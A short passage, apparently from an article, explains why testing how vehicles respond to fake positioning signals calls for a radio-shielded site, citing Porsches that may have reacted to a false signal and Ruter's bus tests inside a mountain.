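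Cutting a machine's link shows only how it behaves without a signal, and the Porsches may have reacted to a false one. To test how a machine responds to false signals, an engineer would have to broadcast fake positioning signals to it, which is safe only in a place that blocks radio, such as the mountain where Ruter tested its buses.
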